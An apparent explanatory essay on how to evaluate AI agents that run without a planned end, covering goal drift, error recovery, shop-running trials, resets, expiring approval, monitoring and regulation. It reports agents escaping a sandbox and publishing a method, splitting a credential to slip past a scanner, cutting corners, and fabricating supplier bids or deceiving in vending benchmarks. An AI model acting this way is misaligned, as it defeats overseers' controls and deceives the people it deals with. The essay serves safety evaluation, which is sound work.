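
Later models may have less of this problem. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that earlier models sometimes mistook a steering message for a new goal and lost track of the original request or its constraints, while Astra takes in new requirements and keeps track of the whole task. A developer's description of its own product isn't strong evidence, but it agrees with the July account that training can reduce forgetting.

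An agent can also remember an instruction and still fail to follow it, in which case repeating the instruction would make little difference.

### Accumulated context

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of an agent's history from that of its instructions. Agents managed a simulated fund with orders to maximise profit, while stakeholders sent messages urging them to buy low-emission stocks instead. Over 30 steps, an older model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted from its goal, but the newer models showed almost no drift.

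Menon and colleagues then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after step 30 and continue for 10 steps with its history in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash kept drifting from the assigned goal. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to it. The newer models had followed the same instructions for 30 steps when working alone, so the inherited history must have caused the drift.

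In another experiment, the agent had to favour low emissions for a first phase and then switch to profit. GPT-4o-mini ran the first phase and ten more steps, then a newer model took over. When the first phase lasted 16 steps, GPT-5.1 and the reasoning version of Gemini 2.5 Flash consistently returned to the right goal within ten steps. When it lasted 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 did. Most of the others recognised the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but kept the low-emission stocks that GPT-4o-mini had bought.

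Each of these experiments had only ten runs per model, and the first takeover used a single GPT-4o-mini history. The effect also varied considerably when Menon and colleagues moved to a simulated emergency room. An agent that always works alone might never produce a history as bad as GPT-4o-mini's. But an agent that runs indefinitely may well inherit notes from an older, weaker version of itself, since developers replace models every few months.

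How quickly agents recover matters as much as how often they go wrong. Suppose the email agent starts ignoring the approval rule with probability a at each step, and once it has lapsed, returns to following the rule with probability b at each step. Over a very long run, it ignores the rule for a fraction a/(a + b) of the time. If a is 1 in 10,000 and b is 1 in 10, the fraction is 0.1%. If b is also 1 in 10,000, the fraction is 50%, and if the agent never recovers, it is 100%. A 1,000-step test that starts with the agent following the rule could hardly distinguish these cases, because the agent would never lapse in about 90% of such tests.

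Agents often recover poorly from their mistakes. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs of agents doing programming, computer use and scientific analysis, some up to 200 steps long. After a first mistake, agents completed the task only 30.5% of the time, and in 38.5% of cases they never noticed the mistake. A step was roughly 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong when the previous step was wrong. This doesn't prove that one error causes the next, because part of the ratio may come from hard tasks producing more errors throughout.

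Errors can also stay hidden for a long time. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 95 failed runs. The original error typically came 18% of the way through a run, and the median gap between the error and its visible symptom was 67% of the run. A test that stopped halfway would often have included the error but missed the failure. In 72% of the runs, something in the history contradicted the error before the failure, but in 88% of those cases no agent acted on the contradiction. Most of these runs lasted at most a few dozen steps, and a language model annotated them, so the percentages are rough.

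### Persistence after obstacles

OpenAI's incidents are the strongest evidence that persistence itself can be dangerous. If each attempt to get around a restriction has an independent 1% chance of working, an agent that makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting through. A restriction that was adequate for earlier models can therefore fail against a new model that is more persistent, even if it is no more skilful at any single attempt.

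Jiang, Luo and Tang (2026), in *Agentic Pressure*, gave agents tasks in which following the rules blocked the goal, such as an urgent trip with a ban on flying. As the pressure increased, GPT-4o's compliance rate fell from 71% to 55%, while its success rate rose from 61% to 69%. This is weak evidence about long runs because the researchers built the conflict into the tasks, rather than letting it develop over time, and used older models. But it suggests that a test in which nothing goes wrong will overestimate how well an agent follows the rules.

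### Running a shop

For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with help from the evaluation company Andon Labs. The agent chose the stock, set prices, dealt with customers, and kept notes because the full history would not fit in its context. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the agent came close to success in some ways, but it lost money and didn't reliably learn from its mistakes.

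After an employee asked why the shop had a staff discount when nearly all its customers were staff, the agent said it would stop offering discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. It may have forgotten its decision, though Anthropic also suspects that its training as a helpful assistant made it grant requests too readily.

A stranger episode began on 31 March, when the agent invented a conversation with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist. The next morning it told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer. It went back to normal after recording in its notes a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never happened. Each invention seems to have built on the ones before, which would make accumulated context the cause. But Anthropic doesn't know what triggered the episode, and a single episode could equally be a rare event that had time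 to occur in a month of operation.

The shop did better later that year with newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and then 4.5, and better tools. By the time of Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report in December 2025, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared, and the business had expanded to New York and London. One of the most effective changes was to make the agent check prices and delivery times before answering a request.

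Anthropic also added a second agent as a manager. The two agents sometimes talked all night, and their messages turned from sales to "eternal transcendence". This is the clearest example of context reinforcing itself, since each message encouraged the next. Firmer instructions eventually stopped it. Anthropic changed many things at once, and its staff had grown tired of pressing the agent for discounts, so it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the agent. Staff could still fool it, for example with an unsupported claim about how their colleagues had voted.

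These trials have since spread beyond one office. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) counts seven machines at different companies, and Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, reports that AI-run stores and cafes followed within a year. But each real shop has its own customers and history, so nobody can rerun it to find out whether a failure was typical.

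In repeated runs of the first version of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated vending business, every model had some runs that went badly wrong, The Decoder reports. Agents misread delivery schedules, forgot orders or got stuck in loops from which they rarely recovered. These failures occurred regardless of the size of the model's context window, so running out of context was probably not the main cause.

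A Vending-Bench 2 run covers a simulated year and takes about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other tests on a slide from an Andon Labs talk that AI Engineer (2026) published. The headline score averages only five runs per model, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, which is few for finding rare failures. Even if a breakdown ruined 45% of a model's runs, five runs would have a 5% chance of missing it.

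The main worry about the strongest models is now how they make their money. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record on the benchmark while fabricating supplier bids, breaking truces and ignoring refunds. It isn't clear that the length of the run caused any of this. An agent willing to invent a supplier's bid might do so on the first day, and a short test that included suppliers would reveal it. The agent also might not do the same in a real business, particularly if it suspected during the benchmark that it was being tested.

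Newer models have not always behaved better, either. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports deceptive behaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, better conduct in Opus 4.8, and a decline in Fable 5. An agent that has run a shop honestly for a year could therefore start cheating suppliers right after an upgrade to a newer model.

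## How can an agent with no planned end be evaluated?

An agent with no planned end may run longer than any test. Developers can make tests more like long runs, or change how the agent operates so that shorter tests are enough. The table compares five designs, which developers can combine.

| Design | What it assumes | What it gives | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match test length to real use | Tested runs resemble real ones | Direct evidence up to the longest tested length | Real runs go on for longer |
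| Hide or randomise the end | The agent can't tell when the test will stop | Behaviour without last-step effects | The agent finds other signs of an end |
| Reset the agent regularly | Every episode starts from the same state | Protection against drift | Files, memory or other agents carry state across |
| Let approval expire | Each new test represents the next period | A limit on total risk | The tests cost ever more |
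| Monitor and pause | The monitor notices trouble in time | Protection against failures nobody predicted | Some harm happens before the pause |

### Tests as long as real runs

According to *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), agents in production typically run about ten times as long as benchmarks test them, and their hazard rises during a run. OpenAI concluded from the incidents it reported in July that evaluations should reflect the lengths of real runs. In one incident, its model searched for an hour before finding a way out of its sandbox, the restricted environment meant to block outside access, so a 30-minute test would have shown only failed attempts.

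The mix of run lengths matters as well as the maximum. Suppose 90% of an email agent's runs last 100 steps and 10% last 10,000, with a constant hazard of 1 in 10,000 per step. A short run fails 1% of the time and a long one 63% of the time, so about 7% of all runs fail, whereas a developer who tested only the typical length would expect 1%.

A length-matched test measures how often long runs fail but not why. Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Residual*, propose pairing each long task with its separate stages. The tester starts the agent at each stage from a correct state, measures its success rate there, and multiplies the rates to predict success on the whole task. The *horizon residual* compares this prediction with the success rate in full runs:

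$$\Gamma=\ln\frac{P_{\text{expected}}}{P_{\text{observed}}}.$$

In their example, an agent succeeds at each of four repairs 80% of the time, so its predicted success rate for all four is 0.8⁴ = 41%. If it completes all four in only 10% of full runs, the residual is 1.41. With 100 trials of each repair and 100 full runs, their formula gives a standard error of about 0.32, so chance is unlikely to explain the gap. The agent's earlier edits may have damaged the code, or it may have lost track of the goal. Finding out which would take further experiments.

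Agents can perform much worse when they have to build on their own earlier work. On ChainSWE, a set of linked programming bugs that Peng and colleagues discuss, agents fixed 58.9% of bugs when they started each one from correct code, but only 36.5% when they inherited their own earlier changes. Nearly half of the later failures were on bugs that the same agents could fix from correct code.

Results from short tests sometimes carry over fairly well to longer runs. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) varied the length of a game in which agents could help each other at no cost to themselves. The models ranked mostly the same over 30 rounds as over 10. But OpenAI's o3 completed 5.3 times as many tasks in three times as many rounds, because it needed time to recover from early confusion. The short version would have been good enough for choosing a model, but not for predicting o3's output.

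A developer can repeat the comparison at 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 steps. If the residual stays near zero, predicting longer runs by multiplying becomes more reasonable. But these runs are too short to reveal a fault that first appears at step 65,537, like the one in the email agent's 16-bit counter.

### Hidden and random ends

An agent that knows when a test will end may change its behaviour in the last steps, as Gemini 3 Pro did when it stopped cooperating in the final round of ten. The tester can prevent this by ensuring that nothing the agent observes reveals the stopping point.

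A random end gives more protection. If the test stops with a fixed probability after each step, even an agent that has learned how the test works can't tell which step will be the last. Adding a maximum length could weaken this protection, because an agent that discovered the maximum could reason backwards from it.

The probability of stopping should also suit the intended use. The machine in the earlier upgrade example should install its upgrade only if the run continues after each step with probability above about 0.794. If a perfectly rational machine knew that a test had a continuation probability of 0.75, it would never upgrade during that test, even if it would upgrade immediately in a run likely to last for years. Real models may also respond to such information, as the largest model in Teo's experiments did.

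Ending test runs at random leaves little evidence about late steps. With a continuation probability of 0.999 at each step, the average run lasts 1,000 steps, but only about 7 runs in 1,000 get past step 5,000. The tester could instead secretly set the length of each run to either 1,000 or 8,000 steps. This gives much more evidence about late steps, but an agent that discovered the two lengths would know, once past step 1,000, that the run would end at step 8,000.

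Hiding when a test ends doesn't remove other limits that an agent may treat as an end. A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once (its context window). Fortune (2025) reports that researchers at the AI company Cognition saw Claude Sonnet 4.5 cut corners or leave tasks unfinished when it estimated that it was running out of this space, even when it had plenty left. A test too short to come near the limit would miss this behaviour, but an agent that runs indefinitely may approach the limit many times.

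Agents may also end the test themselves. *UltraHorizon* (2025), a benchmark of long exploration tasks, found that some models submitted their answers too early and others too late. It therefore tested models with a fixed number of steps and also with no restriction. The unrestricted version is closer to how people use agents, but the fixed one gives better evidence about late steps, since an agent that always stops at step 50 provides no evidence about step 500.

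### Resets and the renewal argument

Suppose that after every 1,000 steps, the developer erases everything the email agent has stored and restarts it from the same state. If its surroundings also reset, each 1,000-step episode has the same probability p of a failure, whatever happened before, so the probability of getting through k episodes without a failure is (1 − p)^k. Mathematicians call this a renewal process. It makes testing much easier, because tests of single episodes are enough to evaluate the endless run.

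Resets help most when the hazard rises during a run. Suppose the hazard at step t is t/100,000,000, perhaps because the agent's history fills up with mistakes. The table shows the probability of at least one failure.

| Total steps | No resets | Reset every 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10,000 | 39% | 4.9% |
| 100,000 | nearly 100% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | nearly 100% | 99.3% |

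The resets stop the hazard from growing, but each episode still has an independent 0.5% chance of a failure, so an agent that never stops is certain to fail eventually. Shorter episodes would delay the failure but not prevent it.

If the hazard falls during a run, resets do harm by returning the agent to its riskiest moment. An agent with a hazard of 1/(t+1)² at step t has a 50% chance of never failing if left alone. With a reset every 1,000 steps, its chance of getting through ten episodes is 0.1%. Resets could also help an attacker who sends the agent a trick email every day. The agent might become suspicious after a few attempts, but a reset would erase that suspicion.

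The renewal argument is much more useful for long-run averages. The average reward per step over an endless run equals the expected reward per episode divided by the expected episode length. If the email agent files an average of 50 messages per 1,000-step episode, its long-run average is 5 per 100 steps, with probability 1. A developer can therefore estimate the average performance of an endless run from enough short episodes, though those episodes can't show that the agent will never make an unapproved deletion.

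All of this depends on the resets being complete, and many developers don't want them to be. An agent that forgot its user's preferences every day would be much less useful. Anthropic offers a feature that partially resets an agent by clearing old material from the context window, but it also offers a memory tool that carries information past that reset and across sessions.

Zhu, Ro and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agents Are Aging Too*, show how much this stored state can matter. They tested ten memory systems over 50 to 200 sessions without changing the language models' parameters, and accuracy generally declined. One simple system kept the full history and searched it for relevant passages, yet its accuracy on stored facts that hadn't changed fell by 37 percentage points between sessions 8 and 50 with two OpenAI models. The search increasingly returned similar facts about other people or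 projects, which had accumulated in the history. The agent rarely said that it didn't know, so users might not have noticed the errors.

Upgrades can also damage stored state. In a memory system that repeatedly rewrites its own notes, replacing Claude Haiku 4.5 with Haiku 5.5 at session 30 reduced the share of facts still in memory at session 50 by 64 percentage points. Systems that store passages or separate facts, rather than rewriting everything, lost almost nothing after the same kind of replacement. Testing the new model with an empty memory would not have revealed the problem.

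A developer can deal with this by starting some test episodes from old states. For example, some of the email agent's test runs could begin with a copy of its memory after 200 days of use. These runs give evidence about day 201, but none about day 2,000 unless the agent's memory has stopped changing in ways that affect its behavior.

State can also survive outside the agent. For example, emails it deleted stay deleted, and other agents remember what it told them. Peng and colleagues warn that clearing the context, repairing the agent's earlier work and replacing the whole environment are different interventions. If a developer replaces the whole environment between tests but clears only the context in real use, the test episodes don't represent the real ones.

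### Approval that expires

A developer can approve an agent for a month at a time and test it again before each renewal. To cap the total risk of failure at 1%, the developer could allow a risk of 0.5% for the first month, 0.25% for the second, 0.125% for the third and so on. These add up to 1%, and the probability of at least one failure can't exceed the sum of the monthly probabilities, even if failures in different months are related.

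By the rule of three, the tests for the first three months need about 600, 1,200 and 2,400 trials without a failure. Each trial must last a month and begin in a state typical of the start of the month it represents. The test for the tenth month needs 307,200 trials, or about 25,600 years of operation, though the developer could run many copies at once.

Even this is too optimistic, because each test has up to a 5% chance of passing an agent whose risk is over the limit. To keep the chance of any such mistake below 5% across all months, the developer must divide that 5% in the same way. The first three tests then need about 740, 1,750 and 4,060 trials.

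Dividing the risk differently can slow the growth in the number of trials. If the monthly allowances shrink in proportion to 1/k², where k is the number of the month, the tenth month requires about 49,000 trials under the simpler rule instead of 307,200. But the number of trials still grows without limit under any division, because allowances that add up to 1% over infinitely many months must shrink towards zero.

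The developer can reuse old trials if nothing relevant has changed, but a change to the agent's memory or underlying model may make them irrelevant. Each month that a real user goes without a failure also counts as a trial, so 10,000 users can provide 10,000 trials in one month if failures are independent and somebody would have noticed them. But those users bear the risk while they provide the evidence.

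Other evidence can replace trials when it shows that the risk is falling. The strongest is a proof that separate software blocks every deletion that lacks a recorded approval. Such a proof covers every month, provided the software and its list of approvals work as described. The developer can also reduce what the agent can do, for instance by removing its permission to delete once the initial clean-up is done. A third option is to make failures reversible. If the agent can only move messages to a folder that keeps them for a year, an unapproved deletion becomes permanent only if nobody notices it within that year.

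Expiry is useful even without a guarantee that covers indefinite operation, because it limits how long an agent can operate on old evidence. If nobody runs the next test, the agent stops by default.

### Monitoring with the power to pause

With a monitor, a developer can bound the risk of unapproved deletions without knowing how long the agent will run or how often it will attempt them. Suppose the monitor catches 99% of attempts before they take effect, and the developer shuts the agent down permanently after the first catch. The agent's first attempt is either caught, which ends the run, or missed, which causes a deletion. The chance that the agent ever makes an unapproved deletion is therefore at most about 1%.

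This guarantee is conditional, so the developer no longer has to forecast how often the agent will misbehave, but the 99% figure has to be right. By the rule of three, about 300 staged attempts with no misses would support that figure at the 95% confidence level. Staging these attempts takes far less time than waiting for rare failures to happen by themselves.

The guarantee weakens if the user keeps restarting the agent. If the chance of a miss is the same each time, the chance of an unapproved deletion is about 10% after ten restarts, and it approaches 100% with unlimited restarts if the agent keeps attempting such deletions. The permanent shutdown also ends the agent's work. A pause protects a safety property, such as no unapproved deletions, but it can't ensure that anyone ever answers the user's email.

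The main argument for relying on monitoring is that nobody can list every failure in advance. One of OpenAI's incidents shows why monitors should check whole runs. After a scanner blocked a model for using an access credential, the model split the credential into two disguised pieces and reassembled them later. Each step could look harmless on its own. Akkil and colleagues suggest that monitors of agent groups could use the early days of a run, when the towns that would collapse already differed from those that wouldn't.

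There are also strong reasons not to rely on it alone. Staged attempts may be easier to catch than real ones, and OpenAI acknowledges that a persistent model can learn what a safeguard misses. In OpenAI's replays, the monitor missed a command that timed out but would otherwise have stopped every process the model had permission to stop. OpenAI judged the misses low in severity, but this one might have been more serious on a different machine.

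Pausing can also come too late. After OpenAI's model escaped its sandbox, it posted a new training method on a public website. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other people had already used the method. False alarms are another problem. A monitor that wrongly pauses the agent once in 10,000 steps would interrupt it 100 times in a million steps, and a user who has dismissed many false alarms may well dismiss a real one.

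Monitoring therefore works best where harm builds up slowly or someone can reverse it. The software needs to block an action such as publishing a secret before it happens, because stopping the agent afterwards achieves little.

### What developers and regulators require

Current rules mostly schedule evaluations by the calendar or by the release of a new model. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. These reports cover all its public models and certain internal ones, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. The company also promises a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

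About once a year, a third party checks whether Anthropic has followed the policy's main procedures, but doesn't judge whether the results were good. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whole companies instead. METR designed the exercise to be repeated periodically, whether or not anyone has released a new model.

Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside the companies. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version before release could not have caught incidents that arose much earlier in development, such as the attack by OpenAI's systems on the AI platform Hugging Face. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November 2026), OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

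The assessments themselves are short. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months at OpenAI examining, among other questions, whether models try to undermine their developers' control during internal use (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). METR's first assessment covers OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests. The review starts in early December, and a fuller one is intended for early 2027.

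The long-running model behind the incidents that OpenAI reported in July was internal. Transluce can examine at least one internal model but can't publish results about it, though it can give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

Critics say that OpenAI has given the assessors much less access than its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

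Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo annual independent third-party audits. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. The auditor checks the developer's compliance with the law and its internal controls. Developers must also review their safety frameworks at least once a year and publish a report before deploying a new or substantially modified model. An auditor could therefore find that a developer had followed its framework even if the framework allowed it to test an agent for an hour and run it for a year.

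None of these requirements ties the length of a test to the length of a run, though some advice comes close. OpenAI says evaluations should reflect real run lengths, and *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) recommends continuous tests over days or weeks to find delayed failures.

Calendar rules can leave gaps of many steps. An agent that takes one step every ten seconds takes about 1.6 million steps in six months. A rule could count steps instead. Approval for a run would then lapse when the run became longer than any on which the developer had tested the agent, unless the developer had a proof or another safeguard that covered the remaining steps.
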